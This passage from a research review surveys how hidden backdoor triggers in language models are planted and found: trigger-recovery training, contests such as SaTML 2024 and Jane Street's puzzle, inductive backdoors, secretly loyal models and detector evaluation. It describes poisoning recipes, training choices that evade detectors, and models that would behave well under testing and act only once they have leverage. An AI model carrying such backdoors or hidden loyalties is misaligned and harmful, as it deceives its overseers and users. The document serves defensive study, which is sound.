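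Shen and colleagues tried reversal training on two smaller models. One had the trigger "SUDO", which switches off refusals, and the other had "Current year: 2024". They asked each model for its trigger and scored each answer by its overlap with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. Both models scored 0 without reversal training. With it, the best of 200 guesses per prompt averaged 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other.

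They then added reinforcement learning. The model reads a request that it should refuse, is told that it may have a backdoor, and proposes one trigger. A frozen copy of the model receives that trigger with ten different requests, and a judge counts how often the copy misbehaves. The reward is

$$
R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\text{ASR}} + R_{\text{ASR}}\,R_{\text{length}}\big) ,
$$

where *R*_ASR is the success rate and *R*_length runs from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, then drops quickly towards zero. A short string that does nothing earns nothing. A string that always works earns 1 if it is one token long and about 0.76 at 20 tokens, but barely more than 0.5 at 30, so the reward steers the model away from long triggers such as lines of verse.

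In one run, the model first proposed "fake weight loss drug", taken from the request, and earned 0.09. It later earned 0.83 with "SUDO" followed by nonsense, and finally 0.975 with "SUDO" alone. After this training, the overlap scores for the five backdoors ranged from about 0.54, where the model found five of the trigger's ten full stops, to 1. The other four triggers were "SUDO", "Current year: 2024", "brutally Scottish" and the sequence "cf, mn, bb, az", which works only in that order.

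One control suggests that the model uses some knowledge of its trigger and doesn't just search by trial and error, guided by the scores of its guesses. With the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", and without a feature that replays earlier good guesses, the model still proposed the exact string 13 times, in roughly 8,000 guesses if the run used the standard settings. It would be very unlikely to produce that string by chance. The method also failed when Shen and colleagues skipped the reversal training, so that training probably makes the trigger accessible to the model, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce it.

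But reversal training needs the poisoned examples. Shen and colleagues assume a company that has the data because customers fine-tune models on its service. "SUDO" appears in 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples, so counting unusual words would also find it. Someone who downloaded only the finished model could use neither method. The searcher also has to know the target behaviour. For the insecure-code model, the question includes a hint that the trigger indicates whether the model is in development.

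That model improved more gradually than the other four. It found many ordinary phrases that led to vulnerable code without being the trigger, and each earned some reward. All five triggers are fixed strings, so the experiment does not show whether a model could identify a topic or situation that acts as a trigger this way.

### Reports that invent a condition

Adapters that make a model describe itself face a similar difficulty. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never mentioned the ciphers in the models described earlier. They suggest this is because the ciphers' names appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to write. If so, a trigger that appears only in the prompt will be hard to report, whatever its form, when the model is trained only on replies.

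The models used to train the adapter had several kinds of triggers, such as an unrelated remark about animals and the string "straw_berry_jam_1010". But the scoring accepts a description of the right category of behaviour even if the details differ, so a high score doesn't mean that the adapter found the trigger condition.

The adapter's reports on two models from the UK AI Security Institute show that it can get the trigger condition wrong. Both models deliberately underperform, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. The adapter claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of its answers about them, against about 16 per cent for models with other quirks. A typical answer was that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user included a password. Passwords were the trigger in the adapter's training examples, and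 it carried them over to these two models, which didn't use them.

Kutsyk and Zieliński found the same problem with both adapters they tested. Many answers named the right behaviour but made up the trigger, for instance that the model switches language when the user greets it in Spanish. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter did far better on the French-cue model than on the |SYNTH| model, but when Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the French-cue model with different fine-tuning settings, the adapter's success fell from 100 to 10 per cent of questions. Training settings can therefore matter as much as the kind of trigger. Even with settings that suited the adapter, the success rate on the |SYNTH| model was only 13 per cent, compared with 27 per cent without an adapter, so the |SYNTH| string may also have been harder to report.

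A defender can easily check whether a reported trigger is invented by adding it to 20 ordinary prompts and comparing the replies with those to the same prompts without it. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the defender can discard the trigger but shouldn't rule out the behaviour, because the report may be wrong only about the trigger.

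## Public contests to find planted triggers

In most of the studies described so far, researchers searched for triggers they had planted themselves, so they could tell when a method was going wrong and adjust it. In public contests, the organisers plant triggers and keep them secret, and outsiders compete to find them.

The Center for AI Safety's Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 used language models trained to write specific strings in response to specific prompts. Entrants received the target strings and had to identify the exact prompts (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). Because they knew the exact targets, they could immediately start a gradient search such as GCG. But many prompts can make a model write a given string, including a plain request to repeat it, so a working prompt is weak evidence that an entrant has found the planted one.

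### Five jailbreak strings

Rando and colleagues ran a contest at SaTML 2024, a machine learning security conference. They planted universal jailbreak backdoors, in which a secret string at the end of any harmful request makes the model comply. Entrants knew the target behaviour and had to find the string.

The organisers trained five copies of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. To plant the backdoor, the organisers imitated a dishonest annotator who adds the secret string to harmful questions and then prefers the harmful answer. These examples made up a quarter of the training data, whereas 5 per cent had been enough in earlier work by Rando and Tramèr.

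Entrants received the weights of all five models, 42,500 questions with pairs of answers, and a reward model, which scores how safe an answer is. A submission consisted of one string *t_j* of 5 to 15 tokens for each model *M_j*. The strings could not contain instructions of their own or make the model repeat one harmful text. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private questions *D* and summed the average rewards *r*:

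$$
\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D} r\big(q,\,M_j(q+t_j)\big)
$$

A lower score means more harmful answers. The contest drew 12 valid submissions, with these results for each model:

| Planted trigger | Score with no string | Score with the planted trigger | Best submitted score | Submitted string most like the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | none with a recognisable piece |
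| Digits and punctuation, beginning "23_" | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | most of the same characters, in a different order |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | broL4bbIll |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | ILoveAppleJuice |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | GlobalWarmingIsReal |

The contest scored triggers by the harm they caused and ignored how closely they matched the planted strings, so the winner recovered less than the runner-up. TML won with a total score of −33.4 without finding a complete trigger. Krystof Mitka came second with −29.7 after finding one trigger exactly and another except for its exclamation mark.

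### Comparing the models' embeddings

TML and Mitka both began with the models' token embeddings. All five models started from the same embeddings, and training should have moved a trigger's tokens unusually far because they appeared unusually often. For each pair of models *r* and *s*, TML measured how far apart the embeddings of each token *i* had ended up:

$$
d_i^{rs} = \lVert v_i^r - v_i^s \rVert_2
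$$

A token from *r*'s trigger should stand out in all four comparisons that include *r*, but a token from *s*'s trigger should stand out in only one of them. TML therefore listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most in each of these comparisons and kept the ones on all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. With 62 candidates, there are about 900 million possible strings of five tokens, compared with 3.4 × 10^22 for the whole vocabulary. TML then searched at random, replacing one token at a time and keeping any change that lowered the reward.

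For the CalatheaOrnata model, 480 candidates remained, which still allow about 2.5 × 10^13 strings. Its embeddings had probably shifted more widely, so its trigger stood out less.

Mitka averaged each token's distances and looked only at tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters. In the last model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase, with some help from the organisers' hints. Mitka then ordered the pieces by comparing how differently the models represented each arrangement internally, which took less computation than generating and scoring replies. Guessing the missing pieces this way works only when the trigger consists of real words.

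The third-placed team, Cod, combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters its best strings, to make harmful replies more likely, and did not use the embeddings. Its results on the punctuation trigger suggest that such searches pick up parts of a planted string. That trigger contains a backslash followed by a vertical bar, and so does Cod's submission. All six submissions that got a negative score on that model contain this pair, and none of the other five do. Random strings had almost no effect on the model, so these teams had very likely found part of the backdoor and not just a jailbreak.

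On the ILoveAppleJuice model, by contrast, seven teams got negative scores, mostly with strings that look nothing like the trigger. TML's string shared no tokens with the trigger but produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. Rando and colleagues describe it as the only submission to outperform a planted trigger, but their results list a second one for the same model, which scored −6.0 against the trigger's −5.2. TML found its string by searching for tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely, which is how one would search for a generic jailbreak. The contest supplied no clean control to test whether the string is one.

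Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same starting point and different triggers. A trusted copy of the original model might work instead if the attacker's training changed the embeddings.

### Jane Street's four models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a puzzle with one small warm-up model and three large ones, each trained to behave dramatically differently when given a hidden trigger. The embeddings would not have helped entrants find the triggers, because the backdoors were in other weights. The organisers did not tell entrants the behaviour or the form of the trigger, so they had to recognise the target behaviour as well as find what triggered it.

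Entrants could download all the weights. The warm-up model was a modified Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which a single good graphics card can run. The other three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters and about 600 gigabytes of weights. Few people can run a model that large, so Jane Street also offered a service that returned the models' replies and internal activations. The service was sometimes slow and had a daily limit.

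Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. Of roughly 100 entrants, about 15 solved the warm-up and three fully solved model 1. Nobody solved model 2 or model 3, and Jane Street did not disclose their triggers. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), which quotes from the announcement, and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (2026) are both by entrants and give matching accounts of the results.

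### Finding the reply before the trigger

The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its target behaviour was to write out the golden ratio in English words, starting "one point six one eight". Some entrants discovered the behaviour before they knew anything about the trigger by exaggerating what fine-tuning had done to the model:

$$
W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})
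$$

Here *W*_base and *W*_tuned are the weights of the public Qwen model and the warm-up model, respectively. Setting α to 1 gives the warm-up model, and larger values amplify the difference between the two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* (2026), by a contest entrant, reports that the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio once α reached about 5 and produced gibberish at 10.

The golden ratio suggested a mathematical trigger, and a few prompts about pi confirmed it. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (2026), another team used the spelled-out number as the target for GCG. Starting from random tokens, the search found strings such as "(pi extraordinarily", which worked alone but less well in front of an unrelated question. When the team optimised over several questions at once, it found two longer strings that also worked on new questions. Both contained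 a form of "pi" and the word "one".

GCG led to the right idea here, although it had returned jailbreaks instead of the planted token in the tests by Hughes and colleagues. The warm-up's trigger was easier to approach because the model reacted to much more than the 15 planted digits. Jane Street acknowledged that the backdoor often fired on general mentions of pi, so the planted string acted almost like a topic. The backdoor even fired on the request "What are the first 31415 digits banana", and sometimes on questions about the constant *e*.

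This leakage helped searchers find the backdoor but made the exact trigger harder to pin down. Because so many prompts produced the same reply, the astrophysicist suspected that the real trigger was still missing and spent a long time looking for it. The warm-up figures therefore show that entrants could find a very leaky backdoor, but they give little indication of how hard it would be to recover 15 exact digits.

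The second team tried two published ideas that did not help. One was a search for recurring fragments, like the one in the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The team started it from the tokens on which the warm-up model and the original Qwen differed most, while the scanner starts from leaked training text, so this was not a full test of the scanner. The other was Anthropic's defection probe, which scored harmless but odd strings about as high as real triggers. The team suspects that backdoors like these do not put a model in a general state of being about to misbehave.

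### Reading model 1 from its weights

Amplifying the large models would have meant running them, which costs a lot, so the astrophysicist instead spent the last day of the contest comparing their weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3. Only three matrices in the attention layers had changed. Kruger counted 485 altered blocks of weights out of 90,427 in model 2, so comparing weights greatly narrows a search.

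Singular value decomposition can then show what a changed matrix responds to. It rewrites the difference between the two versions as a sum of simple parts:

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k\,v_k^{\top}
$$

Each part responds to one input direction *v_k* and writes one output direction *u_k*, with strength σ_k. If the largest part dominates, the change mostly makes the layer respond to inputs along *v_1*. The second team found that the largest part accounted for 60 to 83 per cent of the change in the matrix that reads each token's activations.

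In the early layers, a token's activation still resembles its embedding *e*(*j*), so a searcher can rank the whole vocabulary by how closely each token lines up with that direction:

$$
s(j) = \frac{|\,e(j)\cdot v_1|}{\lVert e(j)\rVert\,\lVert v_1\rVert}
$$

The calculation requires the weights but doesn't run the model. It produces a separate ranking for each layer, which is a lot to read, so the astrophysicist checked which layers had changed in similar directions. Layers 3, 4 and 5 of model 1 formed a group, and tokens containing "O" or ".O" were prominent in all three. The astrophysicist gave Google's Gemini model these tokens and the replies to prompts made from them. After a few rounds, Gemini suggested the Game of Life.

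The Game of Life is a set of rules for a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. When the astrophysicist entered a grid of three rows, ".O.", "OOO" and "...", model 1 counted the live neighbours of each of the nine cells in turn and wrote out the correct next grid. Model 2 treated the same prompt as a drawing and described its shape.

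The trigger worked only in a narrow format but with a range of grids. Putting "Solve this:" in front of the grid or using "X" for live cells stopped the behaviour. At least two different grids worked, and Jane Street's description of the trigger covers starting boards in general. There are 512 possible three-by-three grids alone. A search that adds tokens to ordinary prompts would probably have missed this trigger, because the grid seems to work only when nothing else surrounds it. Someone who already suspected the Game of Life would have needed only one prompt to find it.

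According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this use of singular value decomposition was one of three approaches that led to a solution.

### Confident answers that were wrong

Kruger had used it too. In March, after six weeks of work and more than 5,000 recorded prompts, he announced that he had solved all four models, but all his answers were wrong. He had proposed the system prompt "Current date: October 2025" for model 1, "You are Edward Earth" for model 2, and "You are The Dormant One" for model 3 and the warm-up.

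He asked the models to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times, a test from the sleeper-agent paper. They refused by default and complied when his supposed triggers were present. For model 1, he also tried other months of 2025 and October of other years, and none worked. The evidence looked strong because the effect was repeatable and depended on one exact date, as expected of a planted trigger.

Kruger now attributes the effect to DeepSeek-V3's general tendency to play along with whatever role or setting the system prompt gives it. He had already noticed that the unmodified model would write a reverse shell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and had rightly stopped counting that as a sign of the backdoor. He says this kind of red-teaming needs negative controls to show how often the behaviour occurs without a backdoor. Such controls matter more when many prompts are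 tried. If only one system prompt in 500 made an ordinary model comply, trying 5,000 would yield about ten apparent triggers.

The weights had also contained evidence for the right answer. His rankings for model 1 included many tokens made of "." and "O", but he dismissed them as noise because such tokens are common, and he preferred the clearer word "October". "October" matched his expectations, since the best-known sleeper-agent model reacts to a date.

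*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* also points to dates as a possible trigger in model 1. The test prompt asked for a function that checks a user's password. Without a system prompt, model 1 wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which is safer. With "Current year: 2025." as the system prompt, it compared them as plain text. Removing the colon or moving the sentence into the user's message restored the safe version. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also led to plain text, while 2026 did not. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, an earlier forum post about these experiments, suggests a family of triggers shaped like dates.

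But "Hello." as the system prompt had the same effect as the year, which should have counted heavily against that idea. This result also shows that a sharp boundary is poor evidence of planting. An ordinary model can be almost equally likely to write either of two versions of a function, and then a colon may be enough to change which one it writes.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a better check for another candidate trigger, which was to compare two models' replies to the same prompt. When a request for a haiku was wrapped in the format that models use to call outside tools, model 2 answered in a matching format if the subject was spring, rain or the ocean, but normally if it was autumn or Paris. This seemed a promising sign of a hidden condition until the entrant tried the spring prompt on model 1 and got the same kind of reply.

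The team that used GCG ran more extensive controls but still did not find the planted triggers. When it amplified two of the altered matrices in model 3 tenfold, 40 per cent of the outputs filled with the token "REF". Short prompts containing "REF" also made the unamplified model repeat endlessly. The team assumed this repetition was the target behaviour, chose "ODE" for model 1 and "Secret" for model 2 in the same way, and ran GCG on the full-sized models to find strings that produced these targets. GCG found no comparable strings when the team swapped the targets between models, and no reliable ones on the original DeepSeek-V3.

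The team said that it might not have found the real triggers, and the announced answer for model 1 is unrelated to repeating "ODE". The team's controls make it likely that the effects came from Jane Street's training, but they can't show that Jane Street intended them, because fine-tuning can have side effects and a tenfold amplification exaggerates those too. A clean control would help separate intended effects from side effects, but a defender who has only the public base model and the suspect model would have to build one.

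For the same reason, Kruger may be too hopeful about his proposed remedy of amplifying the weights of model 1, which he thinks would have unmistakably revealed the Game of Life. When the GCG team amplified the large models, it at first got mostly encyclopedia-like text in several languages.

Jane Street listed several other false leads, including German text from model 3 and jailbreaks that made the models behave oddly. Many entrants noticed that greeting the models with "hello claude" made them claim to be Claude, Anthropic's model, but this is a known behavior of DeepSeek models. Entrants could have ruled out the greeting as a trigger by sending it to the public DeepSeek-V3.

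### What the two contests can be compared on

Since teams at SaTML came close to four of five fixed strings, while nobody solved two of Jane Street's three large models, it would be easy to conclude that fixed strings are easier to find than other triggers. But the contests differed in much more than the form of the trigger:

| | SaTML 2024 | Jane Street 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five with 7 billion parameters | one with 7 billion, three with 671 billion |
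| Help for searchers | sibling models, training questions, a reward model | a public base model, a service for replies and activations |
| Target behaviour | known | unknown |
| What counted as success | harmful answers from any allowed string | finding the planted trigger and behaviour |
| Participation | 12 valid submissions | about 100 entrants |

Any of these differences could explain the results. A team at SaTML could test a guess automatically against the reward model, while an entrant in the Jane Street puzzle couldn't tell whether a strange reply was the one that mattered. Comparing the puzzle's own models isn't fair either, because the warm-up and model 1 differ in size and in which layers the organisers altered, and anyone with a good graphics card could experiment freely on the warm-up.

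The unsolved models also can't count as evidence about natural conditions, because their triggers may be fixed strings, which can be hard to recover. No team at SaTML submitted a recognisable piece of CalatheaOrnata, although everyone had that model's weights and knew what the backdoor did. By contrast, three people worked out the Game of Life condition in a model almost 100 times as large.

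## Conditions the model has to infer

Some triggers are conclusions that the model draws from its input, such as that its training ended some time ago or that a certain person would gain from the answer. Inputs that lead to the same conclusion may have no words or subject in common, so a searcher can't list them. The searcher has to guess the conclusion and then write a prompt that leads the model to it.

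### News from after the training data

*ContextBench* includes a model, trained by Price and colleagues in 2024, that reacts to news headlines from after its training cutoff, the end of its pretraining data. An attacker can plant such a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on headlines that appeared between the cutoff and the fine-tuning. Any user who pastes in a recent story sets off the backdoor unknowingly, whereas sleeper agents that react to a stated year activate only when someone states it.

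Most existing test sets consist of older text. If no test prompt mentions an event after the cutoff, the share *q* of prompts that meet the condition is zero, and the test will miss the backdoor however many prompts it uses. The condition is common in everyday use. If one prompt in 200 quoted fresh news, about 600 prompts would give a 95 per cent chance that at least one met the condition. A defender who suspects a date condition can test for it using only current headlines.

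An attacker might want a backdoor to stay inactive until a year after release. Headlines from that period don't exist yet, so the attacker would have to train the model on invented ones, and a tester can invent them too. Whether the tester's headlines activate the backdoor depends on what the model learned. It may have learned to respond to contradictions of its training data, such as a new head of government, or to any event it doesn't recognise. In the second case, almost any invented story would activate the backdoor, but so would a real story from a small town's newspaper ten years ago. Local news from well before the training cutoff would therefore be a good test for leakage.

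A backdoor planted this way still needs examples that pair recent headlines with the target reply, so anyone who has the training data can work out the rule from them. Later experiments used training data without such examples.

### Triggers that never appear in the training data

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) describes inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the target behaviour by generalising instead of memorising. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), gives the example of a model fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. The training examples covered several years but never 1984. When told that the year is 1984, the model adopts the goals of the murderous Terminator from the first film.

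The examples supply only part of this backdoor. They show a character with certain goals and indicate that the year matters. The model learned the plots of both films in pretraining. A rule such as "act as the Terminator would in the stated year" fits every example, and it makes the model act as a villain when the year is 1984.

The target behaviour can be missing from the data in the same way. Betley and colleagues also wrote 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The facts are individually harmless and don't uniquely identify him, yet a model fine-tuned on them took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. A reader's comment below Schneier's post quotes another example from the paper's first figure, in which a model acts like Donald Trump, the 45th US president, "despite '45' trigger not in training data".

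Someone inspecting the Terminator data would find only good behaviour, with no bad replies or odd strings, and a search of the examples for 1984 would return nothing. Extracting the data from the model would not help either. Even a perfect leak would only reproduce the fine-tuning set, so a scanner that takes its candidate triggers from leaked text would test the other years but never 1984. The pretraining text does contain 1984, but nothing distinguishes it from the many other facts there.

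The data can still narrow the search. A person who noticed that the examples state different years could try the missing ones. Testing every year from 1900 to 2100 on 20 prompts takes about 4,000 model calls. Someone who recognised the character would need only one guess. A searcher who thinks about what the examples have in common can therefore find this trigger easily, but a method that only tests what it has extracted cannot. An attacker could make the pattern less obvious by hinting at the year instead of stating it, though the model might then fail to learn that the year matters.

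The held-out name "Joe Biden" in the ToxScreen models is a milder case, since the phrases used in training already refer to him. *Lilith* (2026) studies the related question of whether a backdoor learned from one trigger extends to triggers that were absent from training. If it does, a defender who recovers and blocks only the training trigger leaves the others working.

Inspection can also fail when the poison is in the training data. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, who instructed a Gemma model to love the United Kingdom and collected its short replies to general prompts. They removed all explicit references to the country and trained other models, including GPT-4.1, on the rest. Those models still became favourable to the United Kingdom. Neither using a judge model that knew exactly how the attack worked nor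 paraphrasing every example prevented this. They also report planting password-triggered behaviours that still beat defences, so inspectors can miss a planted condition as well as a constant attitude.

### Loyalties without a password

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of one person or organisation, its principal. The models by Lamerton and Roger do this under one narrow condition. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, describes a broader version that needs no password, in which the model pursues its hidden goal all the time, using its own understanding of the situation. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues that places such models on a scale of activation breadth. The scale runs from models with a narrow trigger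 defined by the attacker to models that continuously assess the context themselves.

At that far end, it is unclear what a trigger search should return. The attacker specifies a goal, and the model judges whether acting now would help the principal and whether the risk of discovery is acceptable. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that inversion methods such as Neural Cleanse rely on a shortcut from some input feature to one fixed output, and that a model acting on its own judgement may have no such shortcut. A prompt that produced disloyal behaviour would reveal only one case in which the model judged action worthwhile, and a nearly identical prompt might not produce that behaviour.

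Hughes and colleagues argue that the most dangerous triggers rely on this kind of situational awareness, and they don't count their own backdoors among the most worrying. In their accompanying post, they criticise data poisoning research, which usually pairs one specific phrase with one specific behaviour, for ignoring how quickly models' situational awareness is growing. They expect a token look-up to fail on more sophisticated triggers, but they haven't tested one that depends on situational awareness.

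They cite a policy report, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) in *AI Integrity*, on the danger of such triggers. It opens with an imagined case from 2028, in which a coding agent plants exploitable bugs only when it sees signs of American software, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. The bugs are rare enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne judged that then-current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone.

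The secret loyalty with the gravest consequences need not be the hardest to find. Two of the three attacks that worry Forethought most use a password. One password turns on a secret loyalty, and the other removes all safety limits, which Forethought considers much less worrying than a loyalty but possibly much harder to defend against. Forethought also says that audits will have great difficulty catching a loyalty behind a password, whereas black-box audits in January 2026 could probably catch one without a password. A loyalty that is always active gives testers many chances to notice it. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about constant political bias, which they consider the easiest kind of subversion to detect.

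### Can a tester stage the situation?

A condition that never occurs in real use is useless to an attacker, so a tester can try to reproduce situations where the behaviour would benefit them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 post, argues that a loyalty would probably require fairly specific and predictable misbehaviour, which realistic tests of those scenarios might catch. It also estimates that there are few plausible principals, with about 25 of high priority, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of rival states, and another 500 to 2,000 of low priority if every technical insider is included.

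A condition can be useful to an attacker and still be rare in a tester's sample. If it arises in one conversation in 100,000, it will occur about 100 times a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations, but a tester who runs 10,000 realistic conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it at all. The tester therefore has to target particular principals and conditions.

Lamerton and Roger propose testing every pairing of a plausible principal with a plausible condition and comparing the results, but expect this to be prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad list. With 25 principals, 40 conditions and 20 automated audits per pairing, a developer would need 20,000 audits, each a whole conversation that a judge must assess. A large developer could perhaps afford that, but 2,000 principals would require 1.6 million audits.

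Their results show that a correct guess can stand out. When hand-written audits supplied both the condition and a politician's name, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyal behaviour 18 per cent of the time for the politician it was trained to favour and 4 to 8 per cent for four others. A tester who didn't know the answer could compare guesses in the same way.

Staging was much less reliable for the three models trained on diluted data, in which 3 to 12.5 per cent of the examples were poisoned. These models showed the target behaviour in 55 to 65 per cent of held-out conversations that met the condition. In 100 automated audits of each model, the behaviour appeared three times in one and never in the other two, even when the auditing agent knew the politician and the condition. Lamerton and Roger conclude that their training produced an especially narrow behaviour, and that an attacker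 with better data could make it more dependable. A loyalty that a well-informed simulation can't provoke may also fail to appear with many real users, which would make the attack less effective.

The audits in which nobody knew who the politician was were too small to rule out success rates below about 10 per cent. They also don't directly contradict Forethought's view that audits could catch a loyalty, because the loyalty in Forethought's example is always active, while the audited models act only under a narrow condition.

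The *AuditBench* results support the reply when the condition is one that testers would think of, such as harm to animals. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports a case from outside the laboratory, in which a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People noticed this without reconstructing any trigger. The case is weaker evidence about a deliberately hidden loyalty, because its maker would train the model not to show its sources.

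Attackers can also design around staged tests. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a backdoor that needs two triggers at once: an American codebase, and a company name or government string that a laboratory's internal tests wouldn't contain. An attacker with insiders at the target could have them put a password into the target's files. The condition would then arise in real use, as the reply requires, but only where the attacker had arranged it.

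A model that can judge its situation could recognise a test. According to the 2026 post that argues for realistic tests, a secretly loyal model would behave well for a long time and act only once it had real leverage, most likely when it could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build. To trigger the behaviour, a tester would have to simulate that moment convincingly.

### Looking for the loyalty instead

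If the condition is too hard to guess, a defender might look for signs that don't depend on it. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests searching a model's internals for deliberation about whether to help its principal. This deliberation might leave a trace even on prompts where the model decides against helping. The idea remains untested, and it requires a method that can distinguish a secret goal from ordinary reasoning about what people want.

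*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* proposes giving the same work to models from different companies and having them check one another. One attacker is unlikely to have compromised all of them, so a secretly loyal model's answers should differ from the rest when it acts on that loyalty. This works on real inputs and doesn't require guessing what the trigger is. It offers less protection if one company's models become too capable for the others to check.

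Planting a loyalty may also take more data than planting a string trigger, which would give data inspectors more to find. Lamerton and Roger taught a 7-billion-parameter model to answer "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" with a declaration of love for the politician. This backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, while the narrow loyalty needed the full file of about 60,000. They attribute the difference to the loyalty's more complex behaviour. The trigger also changed, so the comparison can't show how much extra data an inferred condition needs by itself. A commenter on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* expects it to need little, because a model has already learned who a government is and what it wants. The Terminator result fits that view, since the model filled in from its knowledge the part of the backdoor that the examples left out.

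## How to test detection methods fairly

A detector's score depends on the test models as well as on the detector. If every planted trigger is a short string and every model was trained the same way, a high score shows only that the method finds such strings in such models. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted the same backdoors with more or less training and showed that such a score can mean little.

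### One backdoor, three training intensities

They used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained it either to label film reviews as positive or negative or to recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence pattern. They planted each backdoor in three ways:

| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
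| Moderate | 3% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | once the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | after 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | once the trigger worked 70% of the time |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The moderate recipe resembles the one that most test sets use.

Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradients to reconstruct triggers. The third, a meta classifier, doesn't look for a trigger. It reduces each layer's weights to five statistics, such as the largest value and the average. It learns which statistics are associated with a backdoor from 100 models, half of them backdoored.

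On 140 models from the US government's TrojAI programme, PICCOLO caught 81 per cent of the backdoored models, and DBS and the meta classifier caught 69 per cent each. The results varied far more on the models that Yan and colleagues trained. PICCOLO missed nearly all the backdoors in the film review models even after moderate training. The meta classifier's detection rate on hate speech models fell from 100 per cent to zero when the training intensity changed. Aggressive and conservative training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector.

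Aggressive training teaches the model to react only to the exact trigger, so a gradient search has no direction to follow until it is very close. Aggressive training also moves the weights far from those of the models used to train the meta classifier. Conservative training leaves a gradient to follow, but the trigger barely works, so it may not stand out even when a search reaches it.

Yan and colleagues report a loss of about 5.0 at the true trigger for conservative backdoors, against 0.6 after moderate training. The 5.0 can't be an ordinary average. In a model with two labels, every text that the trigger flips has a loss below 0.69, and the conservative backdoors flipped at least 74 per cent of texts. The remaining texts would need an average loss of about 17, which would require extremely confident predictions. The number may be a sum or use another scale, though the explanation is plausible.

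An attacker loses little by training this way. The conservative backdoors still worked 74 to 91 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean text stayed between 91 and 95 per cent under all three recipes. But Yan and colleagues scored the detectors only on backdoored models in this experiment, so a detector that flagged every model would have scored 100 per cent. They also tested only one small model and only backdoors that change a label.

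### What TrojAI's test models made easy

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes what TrojAI's organisers learned from building 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors. Teams submitted their detectors as software, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had never seen. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they could still improve a detector by trial and error against the hidden models. The organisers held back another set of models to measure how much of each score came from this. They found that detectors easily overfitted to a round's particular characteristics.

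Some triggers can be found without knowing anything about the target behaviour. One language model had the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", which is rare in ordinary text but appeared so often in the poisoned examples that the model completed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer" every time. A searcher could find such a trigger by trying every word and looking for a continuation with unusually high probability. This wouldn't work on a one-word trigger or a trigger that is a topic people raise in many different ways.

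The organisers responded by changing the target behaviour. In later models, the trigger made the model answer a question correctly and then drift into advertising an invented product. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, as in all of TrojAI's text models, so the programme's scores on language models don't measure how well methods detect triggers based on style, topic or situation.

How the organisers made the models also affected which detectors did well. When they fine-tuned many models from one public original, methods that analyse weights did well because they could look for unusual changes from that original. When they trained each model from scratch, there was no original to compare with, and trigger inversion did better. If the contest had used only one kind of model, that choice could have determined which approach ranked first.

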